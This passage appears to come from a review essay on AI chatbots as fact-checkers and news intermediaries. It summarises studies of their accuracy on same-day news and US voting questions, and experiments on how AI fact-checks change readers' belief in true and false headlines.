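Disagreement between models is easy to exaggerate, however. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by a fact-checking platform, had five leading models rate 1,000 claims from its users on a five-point scale and reports that they disagreed on 63% of them. If that means at least one model differed, the figure is compatible with fairly reliable models. Five models that each independently picked a claim's usual label 82% of the time would all agree on only 37% of claims.

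### News from the same day

Answering accurately is hardest for a chatbot when a story is hours old and no fact-checker has written about it. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, the paper behind the Stanford audit of chatbots' news sources. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they generated 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's articles on six BBC services, 2,100 in total across six languages. Each question had five options and asked for a detail such as a figure or a place. Six chatbots answered with their own web search switched on.

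Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead means little. The best systems can find and report new facts. The researchers then changed the test in three ways, each time using either some of the original questions or new ones. The ranges are across models, except in the second row, where they are across graders.

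| Change to the test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Search switched off | 89–97% | 51–61% |
| Answer options removed | 87% | 70–71% |
| A false detail added to the question | 88–96% | 19–70% |

The scores in the first row partly reflect the answer options. The events happened after the models' training data ended, and guessing at random among five options would be right 20% of the time, yet models without search got more than half right. They must have used general knowledge to rule out many distractors, although the researchers had designed the distractors to prevent this. Removing the options lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 22 points and Grok 4's by 13, so the multiple-choice format had raised the weaker model's score more.

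The last row is closest to fact-checking, because people who have heard a false claim often build it into their question. For example, someone might ask why Collins's support for Trump fell after his first term, although it rose from about 90% to 94.6% by CQ Roll Call's figures. In the study, the most vulnerable model accepted such invented details 64% of the time. Noticing the error and finding the right answer were separate skills. The chatbot that spotted the most false details (80%) came second in accuracy on these questions, behind one that spotted 59% but was better at finding the right article.

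More than 70% of errors in the main test came from search. Either the chatbot found nothing relevant, or it found a different article on the same subject and answered from that. Only 3% came from misreading the right source. DeVerna and colleagues concluded from their PolitiFact test that models mainly lack access to the right information. These results support that conclusion better than their own experiment did, because here no ruling was attached to the evidence. But looking up a figure is easier than deciding whether an omission makes a claim misleading, so we can conclude little about half-truths from these results.

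Chatbots were 79% accurate on questions from BBC Hindi, compared with 89–91% for the other five services. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, for example, they relied on English pages that gave 10–12%, but the figure in the Hindi article was 7%. Their searches seem to work worst where English coverage is thin. Searches may also work poorly for claims by local politicians in any language, and fact-checkers rarely examine those claims.

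### Questions about voting

Errors are easier to count when the law determines the answer to a question. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections. The researchers worded their questions using Google's autocomplete suggestions, put them to seven AI products, and had collected 151,872 answers by late October 2026.

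In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a step. Error rates varied more by product than by question. About a third of Claude's answers contained a wrong or outdated fact, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about one in fourteen. The products gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

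The companies dispute parts of this. In an NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) includes Anthropic's objection that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on Claude's website. NPR also ran its own test, in which four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pushed, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

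Audits of the same products can give very different error rates. Gardner's nonprofit found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its questions, including those about candidates and policies. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in May the company Forum AI had found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. The questions and standards differed, and counting answers with at least one error also penalizes long answers. An answer that makes ten statements, each with an independent 96% chance of being right, has about a one in three chance of containing a mistake. A benchmark that asks for one label per claim doesn't measure how errors accumulate in longer answers.

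### Errors around the verdict

A chatbot can get the verdict right and still mislead, as happened in Full Fact's trial. The charity's reporters asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles. A benchmark that scores only the verdict would count this answer as correct, even though it could leave the user with a new false belief.

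In the same trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact had published its article. In most of the errors, however, models accepted fake or miscaptioned pictures as real. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the images or videos themselves. That objection matters for comparing models, but many users would also paste a link.

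Chatbots mostly debunked the stories in NPR's test of state propaganda. This seems to contradict Full Fact's results, but timing may explain the difference. Huo reports that NPR's 30 questions concerned narratives that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so corrections to many of them had had weeks or months to reach the web. Full Fact asked its questions just before it published its own corrections. Chatbots may be good at repeating a published correction but poor at debunking a claim before one is published.

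Full Fact is developing a benchmark because it says no independent body systematically evaluates whether AI services give accurate, timely and consistent answers. Based on its trial, a useful design would be to ask each question before and after a fact-check is published, which would separate what a model can work out from what it can look up. A fair test would also include true claims, which Full Fact's reporters may seldom have reason to write about.

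### What AI verdicts do to readers

A wrong verdict does harm only if somebody believes it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, with 2,159 Americans and ChatGPT 3.5, which is now long out of date. Participants saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Some participants saw no fact-check, some saw ChatGPT's, some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's, and some saw one written by people.

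The experiment measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points when participants had to see them, but a change that small could be due to chance. So the experiment did not show that AI fact-checks reduce discernment overall, although the title might suggest it did.

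Most of the harm came from ChatGPT's answers on six headlines. It correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave unsure answers on the other two. It labeled three of the true headlines true and four false, and gave unsure answers on the other 13. Belief in the four true headlines labeled false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines with unsure answers rose by 9.1 points. Weighted by the number of headlines in each group, these changes account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points.

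The comparison with human fact-checks is therefore mostly a comparison between accurate and inaccurate information. The human checks worked largely by raising belief in true headlines, by almost 16 points, but ChatGPT could confirm only three of those headlines. GPT-5.4 mini's tendency to reject true claims would be harmful in the same way, however accurate it is on an archive of falsehoods. Research that Wack and Warren cite found that people are already worse at recognising true news than false news, so a chatbot that errs towards "false" would reinforce this weakness.

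Later experiments are more favourable to AI. Renault and colleagues showed LLM fact-checks to 1,592 Americans and found that beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checks. USAPP (2025), a blog of the London School of Economics, describes an experiment that randomly paired invented social media posts, most of them endorsing false statements, with different kinds of fact-check or none. Its headline finding is that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement. But Renault and colleagues also found that Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew that Grok had written them, which did not happen with Perplexity. Benchmarks leave out the source of a verdict, which can affect whether people accept it when they use real products.

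In a March 2026 YouGov poll that Full Fact (2026) commissioned for its annual report, only 20% of UK adults trusted AI tools to provide accurate information, though this was more than twice the 9% who trusted political parties. Full Fact wants the law to require AI systems to state their sources and how uncertain they are. In an experiment with ChatGPT, "unsure" answers made people more likely to believe false headlines, which suggests that the wording of such statements would need testing.

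Chatbots may also lead people to write fewer fact-checks. In a study reported by Indicator, Zhou and Hou used Community Notes activity from the three months before Grok's launch on X to project how it would have continued without Grok. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below that projection. Other changes on X at the time could have contributed. Chatbots with web search score best when somebody has already published a correction, so if people write fewer corrections because they can ask a chatbot, the chatbot's answers will probably get worse too.
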